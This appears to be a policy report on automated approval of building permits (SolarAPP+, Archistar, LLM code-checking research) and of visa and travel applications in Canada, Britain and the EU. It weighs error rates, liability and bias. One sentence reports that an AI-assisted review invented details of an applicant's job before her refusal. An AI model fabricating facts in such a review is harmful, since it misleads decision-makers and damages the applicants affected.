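Archistar's *AI Plan Review Platform* quotes customers who report time savings of about 50% and 54%, but the vendor chose these testimonials, and they are not an independent evaluation. The county's presentation mentions checking the program for accuracy but gives no figure. In LA County's *Rebuilding Together* (2026), Archistar says that some cities let the tool fully approve plans with no technical review. To do the same responsibly, Los Angeles would first need to know how often staff find violations in plans that the software passed.

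### Instant permits for rooftop solar

The clearest example of automatic permitting is SolarAPP+, a platform for rooftop solar panels in the United States that the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) developed. A contractor enters the details of a planned system, and the software checks them against model codes. If they comply, the contractor gets a permit at once. After the installation, a local inspector visits with a checklist that the software produced.

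Contractors submitted 18,906 permits through SolarAPP+ in 2023, according to *SolarAPP+ Performance Review (2023 Data)* (Cook, Akar and colleagues, 2024). *SolarAPP+ Performance Review (2024 Data)* (NLR, 2026) reports 37,393 for 2024. The platform's operator said in a statement carried by Energy Jobline (2026) that the total had passed 100,000 by January 2026.

Legislation has driven much of the platform's adoption. Of the 97 local authorities that had fully adopted it by the end of 2023, more than 70 did so in the final months of that year, largely because California had begun requiring automatic permits. Progress is slower elsewhere. A scorecard gave 46 of the 50 states a D or an F for solar permitting, according to pv magazine's *New report finds adoption of solar permitting best practices eludes even the best states* (2026).

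The typical SolarAPP+ project took 14.5 fewer business days from application to passed inspection than a traditionally permitted one in 2023, and 12 fewer days in 2024. In 2023 the median traditional review took seven business days, and 13% of traditional permits took more than 30.

Savings in staff time are less certain, because the laboratory calculated them from an assumed 25 to 60 minutes per manual review. It estimated savings of 15,400 hours in 2023, or 49 minutes per permit, and 18,400 hours in 2024, or 30 minutes per permit. Introducing the software can also be slow. According to Cook and colleagues, the authorities that had adopted it by the end of 2023 took a median of 505 days to go from first contact to a pilot.

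Failed inspections give some idea of whether faster approval leads to worse installations:

| Data | SolarAPP+ | Traditional permits | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, seven authorities | 17% | 27% | Share of inspections failed |
| 2023, 11 authorities | 35% | 29% | Projects that failed at least once |
| 2023, without Phoenix | 23% | 26% | Projects that failed at least once |

NREL did not consider the 2021 difference significant. The six-point gap in 2023 is unlikely to be due to chance, since the data cover more than 10,000 inspections. It is largely due to Phoenix, which issued the most SolarAPP+ permits and was one of the few places where those projects failed inspection more often than others. Cook and colleagues concluded that instant permits do not cause problems at inspection. That is plausible for most places, but someone should investigate why SolarAPP+ projects failed more often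 in Phoenix.

These evaluations were not independent, since the laboratory that built the tool also assessed it. The laboratory acknowledges that it did not control for differences between installers. Installers could often choose whether to use SolarAPP+, and the more competent ones may have been more or less likely to do so.

Failed inspections are also a poor measure of wrong approvals. Poor workmanship alone accounted for 71% of the failures with a known cause. About 17% occurred because the installation did not match the approved plan or the checklist was missing. To estimate how many approved designs the software should have rejected, an engineer would have to re-examine a random sample of them, much as auditors did with Baltimore's speeding tickets.

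The inspection matters because the software checks only what the contractor typed, and the inspector may be the first official to compare this with the roof. The California Energy Commission's *Resolution* approved a grant of almost $4 million to add virtual inspections supported by AI. If software eventually checks the contractor's photographs as well as the application, a system could go from design to final approval without any official examining it.

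### Language models and building codes

Writing a test for every clause by hand is slow, and codes change. *Towards an automated AI-based framework for floor plan compliance checks* (2026) calls rule interpretation one of the most complex stages, because the rules were written for people. Researchers are therefore trying to use language models to translate the rules.

Shi and colleagues trained a small model on regulations from Singapore paired with working programs, using 664 pairs for training and 68 for testing. The model produces only an outline of each program, because full programs would be more likely to contain plausible but incorrect code. After ordinary training, they rewarded the model for outlines that resembled the correct ones. This reduced one measure of the remaining text differences by up to 41% and a measure of structural differences by up to 21%. Some regulations appear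 in both the training and test data, which may inflate the results. The scores measure how closely an outline matches the reference, but not whether the finished program would check a building correctly.

An earlier system by Zhang and El-Gohary, which did not use a large language model, checked buildings against one chapter of a US model code. According to Shi and colleagues, it found 98.7% of violations with a precision of 87.6%, so about one in eight reported violations was a false alarm. Other chapters may be harder to check.

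Reading drawings is a separate difficulty. *Training-Free Agentic Computer Vision for Structural Component Detection* (2026) describes vision-language models as unreliable at counting and judging spatial relations. It cites an average accuracy of 58%, but that figure comes from an older test of four models, so current ones may do better. Its own system leaves geometric measurement to conventional software and uses the model mainly for interpretation. In *Automatic Building Code Review* (2025), a language model similarly calls fixed tools to read the geometry. This approach is sensible because calculating a measurement such as the width of a corridor doesn't require a language model.

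Seattle DJC's *Can AI be used to speed the permitting process?* (July 2026) describes a tool that was 87% accurate at finding missing items in applications and 92% accurate at assessing design compliance. If the second figure applies to individual clauses and errors are independent, the tool would get every clause right in only about 2% of plans checked against 47 clauses (0.92⁴⁷). To get every clause right in 95% of plans, it would need 99.9% accuracy per clause. An accuracy of 92% is useful for warning an architect about likely problems, but far too low for issuing permits without review.

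### Why approvals come first

Germany has automated a simpler kind of permission, car registration. Since September 2023, owners have been able to register a car online and drive it immediately with a provisional document. Software checks facts such as insurance and roadworthiness against official records. A German rule allows fully automated decisions only where the authority has no discretion, and registration fits that rule because these checks require no judgment.

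Agencies often automate only the approvals and send everything else to staff, as Canada does with some immigration applications. A refusal has to give reasons and may end up in court. There is also a statistical reason. Suppose 90% of 10,000 applications comply with the rules, and software judges 95% of both good and bad applications correctly. (These figures are invented.)

| Software's result | Complies | Does not comply | Share wrong |
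|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 8,550 | 50 | 0.6% |
| Fail | 450 | 950 | 32% |

The same software would make very few wrong approvals, but nearly a third of its refusals would be wrong. Automating only the approvals would still spare staff 86% of the work. But the 50 wrong approvals could do more harm than the 450 wrong refusals if some are for unsafe buildings, so an agency should consider the likely harm as well as the error rate when choosing its threshold.

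### Liability for a wrong approval

A permit rarely protects the owner if the plans break the rules. Under the model building code that most US states use, issuing a permit does not authorise a violation, so the owner may have to pay for corrections and then try to recover the money from the designer or builder. Singapore also leaves responsibility with the professionals. If the automatic checker in CORENET X reports problems, the architect or engineer is told to review the design and confirm that it complies before submitting it.

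Suing the authority is harder in some countries than in others. In *Murphy v Brentwood* (1991), the House of Lords held that an English council was not liable for a homeowner's financial loss after it approved defective foundations. In *Kamloops v Nielsen* (1984), Canada's Supreme Court held a city partly liable where officials knew that a house's foundations were inadequate but failed to enforce the rules.

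California gives public bodies immunity for permit decisions that involve discretion. In *Morris v. County of Marin* (1977), the state's Supreme Court refused to apply this immunity to a county that had issued a building permit without the required proof of the builder's workers' compensation insurance. An instant permit also involves little or no discretion, so an injured person could argue that the immunity does not cover it. An authority that automates approval should record the software version, the applicant's entries and the result for each clause of the building code, so that a court can tell whether the contractor entered false data or the software applied the wrong rule.

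### When silence counts as consent

Even where agencies use no software, some permits are granted without anyone examining the application. Under the EU's Services Directive of 2006, an authorisation for a service business generally counts as granted if the authority misses its deadline, although countries can make exceptions. France and Italy apply similar rules to many building permits. In France the usual deadline is two months for a house and three for most other buildings.

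These rules protect applicants from slow officials, but a small staff shortage can eventually lead to a steady flow of permits issued without examination. In an invented example, an office receives 100 applications a week, can examine 90, and has 60 days to decide each one. Its backlog grows by ten a week, and after about 77 weeks the wait reaches 60 days. From then on, roughly ten applications a week, or 520 a year, are approved unexamined because the deadline passes, although the total number of permits issued would look normal.

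A permit granted because a deadline has passed is not an automated decision, since software does not determine the outcome, but no one has reviewed the application individually. French authorities can withdraw an unlawful building permit within three months, but this helps only if someone examines the file in that time. An automatic check on the day of filing could reduce the risk of unlawful permits by showing staff which applications to examine before the deadline.

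Under a self-certification pilot described by Fox-Sowell in StateScoop, Los Angeles doesn't review the plans of qualifying houses of up to three storeys that replace ones lost in the fires. Inspectors still visit the finished buildings, but by then fixing a mistake that a reviewer could have corrected on paper may require rebuilding part of the house.

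## Sorting visa and immigration applications

Immigration departments, like building authorities, mostly let software approve applications and leave refusals to staff. The main dispute is whether officers treat applicants less favourably when the software has not approved them. Canada offers the best evidence because its immigration department, IRCC, must publish assessments of most of its tools.

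### Automatic approvals in Canada

Since 2018, IRCC has used two software models to sort visitor visa applications, one for applications from China and one for those from India. In January 2022 it updated both models and added a third for all other countries, according to IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note for the minister.

To develop the rules, analysts use machine learning to identify the kinds of application that officers have usually approved. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of the system by Canada's National Research Council. Refusals were a fairly small share of past cases, so the analysts left out some of the approvals to help the models learn to distinguish the two. The models are decision trees. The council suggested trying more complex models, such as neural networks, but IRCC kept the trees because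 they are easier to explain.

A file may count as routine if, for example, IRCC has approved a visit by the applicant in the past ten years. The tool then approves the applicant's eligibility and leaves the rest to an officer, as with visitor records. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) reports that this makes assessing the eligibility of simple files 87% faster. IRCC also has officers fully review some of the files selected for automatic approval. The share of these files that officers would have refused is the best available measure of wrong approvals.

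IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists how far software can go in each programme:

| Application | What software can approve | Who or what wrote the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor visa from abroad | Eligibility | Officers and machine learning |
| Permanent residence for a spouse or partner | Eligibility of sponsor and applicant | Officers and machine learning |
| Work permit extension | Eligibility | Officers |
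| Privately sponsored refugee | The sponsor's part | Officers |
| Study permit | Nothing, it only assigns files to officers | Officers |
| Electronic travel authorisation | The whole application, in some cases | Officers |
| Emergency travel from Ukraine | The whole application, in some cases | Officers |

In the last two programmes, software can approve an application that no officer has opened. Canada approved about 960,000 applications under the Ukraine measure, but it is unclear how many of them were approved by software.

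IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* reports that the department has assessed more than 7 million applications using rules derived from machine learning. That total covers several programmes and includes applications that the software sorted but did not approve, so it is not a count of automatic approvals.

### What Chinook does

Chinook, a separate tool, makes no decisions but has attracted more controversy than the sorting models. It copies information from IRCC's case system into an Excel spreadsheet. An officer can then see many applications on one screen and complete administrative steps in batches (Meurrens, *Chinook*). A sample study of overseas offices in December 2020 found efficiency gains of 18% to 30% (IRCC, *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making*, 2024).

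Officers can also enter risk indicators and keywords, which Chinook displays beside matching applications. They use some to flag a suspected trend and others to identify applications that may need a quick decision, such as those for a wedding or conference. IRCC keeps the terms secret to avoid helping fraudsters. It doesn't track their use overall, so it has no ready figures on whether flagged applicants do worse, though it could work this out from the notes on individual files.

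Mario Bellissimo, an immigration lawyer, told Daily Hive about a case in which the refusal reasons had exactly the same timestamp as the processing of the application. This could mean that nobody read the file, but an officer who reviewed it first and then recorded the result in a batch might produce the same timestamps.

### Whether sorting affects the outcome

IRCC says that none of its tools can refuse an application or recommend refusal, and the published descriptions of the sorting tools support this. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* mentions one possible exception, which involved generative AI rather than a sorting tool. The Toronto Star had reported that IRCC refused a permanent residence applicant after an AI-assisted review invented details of her job. IRCC does not allow staff to use generative AI in deciding applications.

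Even if no tool recommends refusal, an officer may treat the lack of an automatic approval as a warning. IRCC trains officers not to do this, according to a government reply published by openparliament.ca (2024). IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) states that officers handling work permits receive a spreadsheet showing how the tool sorted each file. For visitor visas, Das and colleagues report that officers do not receive the system's analysis, but an officer who has to assess an applicant's eligibility can infer that the tool did not approve it.

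Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that officers are more likely to look for reasons to refuse a file once it has been flagged as high-risk. She cited internal IRCC figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary residence application, which leaves little time to overcome a bad first impression. However, she had seen risk indicators mentioned in officers' notes only a handful of times in thousands of cases, so the notes provide little direct evidence of this effect.

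Past refusals could also disadvantage applicants without influencing the officer. If officers used to refuse a group too often, a model trained on their decisions would class fewer applicants from that group as routine. More of them would then face a full review and wait longer, even though the software had refused nobody. Unfair decisions by officers are a realistic concern, since in 2022 a parliamentary committee examined low study-permit approval rates among French-speaking Africans, which had fallen to 27%, and concluded that racial bias was a factor.

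IRCC uses another tool to look for fraud patterns in past cases. A special unit investigates new applications that match these patterns, and the officer who decides the case sees only the unit's findings. Schwarzmann (2024) argues in *The Computer Says So* that this merely moves the risk of automation bias to the unit, whose staff may look harder for problems in the files the tool selects. IRCC doesn't record applicants' race or ethnicity, so it cannot directly test whether the tool affects some groups more than others. It does know their citizenship and could at least compare results on that basis.

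Simply comparing refusal rates would not settle the dispute. In an invented example, officers would refuse 2,000 of 10,000 applications if they reviewed them all. A tool then approves 4,000, of which officers would have refused only 40. Officers would refuse 1,960 of the remaining 6,000, so the refusal rate among the files they review would rise from 20% to 33% even if they judged every file as before.

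IRCC could test the effect by randomly splitting the files that the tool classed as complex into two halves. Officers would receive the first half in the usual way and the second mixed with routine files, with any sign of the sorting removed. If officers refused 33% of the first half and 30% of the second, about 3,800 files in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial of this size would be feasible, since IRCC sorts hundreds of thousands of temporary residence applications a year, according to New Canadian Media.

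Existing records could provide a weaker test. Automated sorting began about four years earlier for applications from China and India than for those from other countries, so researchers could compare how refusal rates for similar applications changed in each group. The pandemic disrupted travel in the same period, which would make the results harder to interpret.

### How applicants explain their results

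Das and colleagues, at the University of Toronto, compared official documents about the visitor visa system with what applicants wrote on Reddit. They collected 3,227 posts from five forums on Canadian immigration in September 2025. Software grouped the posts by topic, and the researchers read those in the three groups specifically about visitor visas.

Applicants tried to work out the criteria from one another's results. One asked why C$1,500 was not enough for a friend who needed a transit visa for a four-hour layover. Others wondered whether their nationality or a US visa would affect the processing time. People also described how delays and refusals disrupted their lives. One pregnant woman, for example, wanted her parents with her for the birth.

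The researchers conclude that documents that help auditors understand the system do little for applicants. Their conclusion is convincing, but the study does not show that the sorting caused any refusal or delay. The three groups made up only about 5% of the posts, or roughly 160, and people with a problem are more likely to post. Official figures also show that waiting was a common problem. At the end of September 2025, a visitor visa took 63 days, compared with a service standard of 14, according to IRCC's *Processing Times and Service Delivery* (2025).

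### Chinook in court

Canada's Federal Court has not accepted that the use of Chinook is enough to overturn a refusal. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) reviews the main cases. In *Haghshenas* (2023), the court found that an officer had made the decision and held that the use of AI does not determine whether a decision is reasonable. In *Raja* (2023), the applicant lost because he had no evidence that Chinook had caused the officer to overlook anything.

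Applicants have had more success challenging the reasons for a refusal. In *Safarian* (2023), the officer's notes were mostly standard phrases that Chinook appeared to have generated. The court accepted that officers may use such phrases, but set the refusal aside because the reasoning was illogical. In *Khosravi* (2023), the officer had not properly considered the applicant's study plan.

*Mehrara* (2024) shows how difficult it is to prove that Chinook caused a mistake. The court set aside the refusals because the officer had not dealt with detailed evidence about the applicant's career, but it found no sufficient link between that error and Chinook. It also cautioned that routinely deleting material Chinook generates may not be best practice, especially if the material contains risk indicators. An applicant who has to prove that an indicator influenced the officer may need that material.

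The rulings protect applicants who receive poor reasons and can afford to go to court, but they offer little help to applicants if the sorting only made them wait longer. Yameena Ansari, another immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that there is no formal way to challenge how the system classified a file.

### What impact assessments reveal and leave out

Canada requires departments to publish an algorithmic impact assessment before they start using software that makes or supports decisions about people. The assessment is a questionnaire whose answers are scored to place the system at one of four impact levels. The assessment for visitor visas has 65 questions about risks and 41 about safeguards. Only nine of the risk questions ask for a detailed explanation.

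These assessments make some useful facts public. The one for the work-permit tools, for example, discloses that officers see a spreadsheet showing how the tools sorted each file, and that the tools use only rules written by staff. Some of its other answers are hard to reconcile. IRCC stated that the stakes of work-permit decisions are very high, but that the tools would have "little to no impact" on applicants' rights or economic interests because they cannot refuse anyone. IRCC thereby assumed that sorting does not affect refusals, which is the point in dispute. It also answered that the algorithm would not be a "(trade) secret", although it keeps the rules confidential. The question may refer only to a vendor's trade secrets, but the answer could easily mislead a reader.

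Departments score their own systems, and the score determines which safeguards apply. Only systems scored at level 3 or 4 require a person to make the final decision. All seven assessments listed in IRCC's *Q-1772* (2023) gave a score of level 2, including the one for the Ukraine measure, under which software approved some applications outright.

Departments must also publish a peer review, or a summary of one, for each Level 2 system. Schwarzmann found only three such reviews in September 2024, when departments had published 22 assessments, ten of them from IRCC. The Treasury Board, which oversees the rules, can withdraw a department's funding for breaking them, but had never done so. IRCC reports that it has fully complied.

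The software that handles travel authorisations needs no assessment because it is older than the requirement. The questionnaire therefore does not cover one of the few Canadian systems that can approve an application without an officer. It would be more useful if it required agencies to report results, such as the share of applications approved automatically, how often officers disagree with those approvals, and refusal rates by citizenship.

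### Britain's streaming tool

The UK Home Office's streaming tool rated visa applications green, amber or red. The department had used it since at least 2015, according to a campaign group cited in Euronews' *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge* (2020). The tool gave applicants of certain nationalities a higher risk score. Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), an account from the claimant's barristers, adds that officials examined these people's applications more sceptically, took longer over them and refused them much more often.

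Those refusals could then justify keeping the nationality on the list. In an invented example, 10% of applicants from each of two countries deserve a refusal, and the Home Office lists any country with a refusal rate above 15%. By chance, the rates one year are 16% for the first country and 14% for the second. If extra scrutiny adds ten percentage points, the first country's rate will be about 20% the next year, while the second's will fall back to about 10%. The first country will stay on the list indefinitely, although its applicants are no more likely to deserve a refusal than the second's.

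The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool with support from Foxglove, a legal non-profit. The charity argued that using nationality was direct race discrimination and that the feedback loop made the tool irrational. The Home Office stopped using the tool in August 2020, before the case was heard, and promised to consider unconscious bias and the use of nationality when redesigning it (UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020)). It did not accept the charity's allegations, and no court ruled on them.

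A minister later told parliament that the tool had not used AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *Visas* (2024). Many descriptions of the case get this wrong, but a simple list of nationalities can discriminate as effectively as a machine-learning model.

The replacement, the Complexity Application Routing Solution, uses "person-centric attributes" to classify applications as complex or non-complex. The Home Office introduced it for visit visas, then extended it to students in August 2023 (Home Office's *Complexity application routing solution* (2023)) and to refugees' family members in April 2025. Kapadia, an immigration lawyer, writes that the Home Office promised not to use nationality in the new systems. But if the system uses an attribute such as previous travel, it could still favour nationalities whose citizens can visit more countries without a visa.

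The borders inspectorate's *An inspection of visit visa operations* (ICIBI, 2023) found the new routing generally accurate but reported that nobody was routinely checking how effective it was. Accurate routing does not show that officials judge the people in each queue fairly, so the Canadian experiment would be worth running in Britain too.

### Travel authorisations in Britain, the EU and the United States

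Visitors who don't need a visa increasingly need an online authorisation before they travel. Software decides a much larger share of these applications than of visa applications, because governments consider most such travellers low-risk and ask them for little information.

| System | What is known about automatic decisions |
|---|---|
| UK ETA | Most people who apply through the app get an automatic decision within minutes |
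| EU ETIAS | The European Commission expected software to approve about 95% |
| US ESTA | More than 99% approved from 2008 to early 2012, but the share without an officer is unclear |

The Home Office publishes ETA applications and outcomes by nationality. These figures could reveal large differences in refusal rates between nationalities, but neither they nor the American figure shows how many applications an official examined.

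ETIAS will compare applications with police and migration databases, a watchlist and risk indicators that can include age, nationality, residence and occupation. If nothing matches, the system issues the authorisation. Otherwise, staff verify the match and officials in one of the participating countries decide. If 95% of applications produce no match, as estimated, 20 million applications would leave a million for staff to check.

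Under a timetable announced in 2025, ETIAS was due to start in the last quarter of 2026. For at least six months after that, travellers without an authorisation could still enter. Even if the EU kept to that schedule, ETIAS would have produced only a few weeks of results by the end of 2026.

Travellers refused under the EU system can appeal in the country that made the decision. In Britain and the United States they generally cannot appeal and have to apply for a visa instead, which at least gives them another chance to have an official consider their case.
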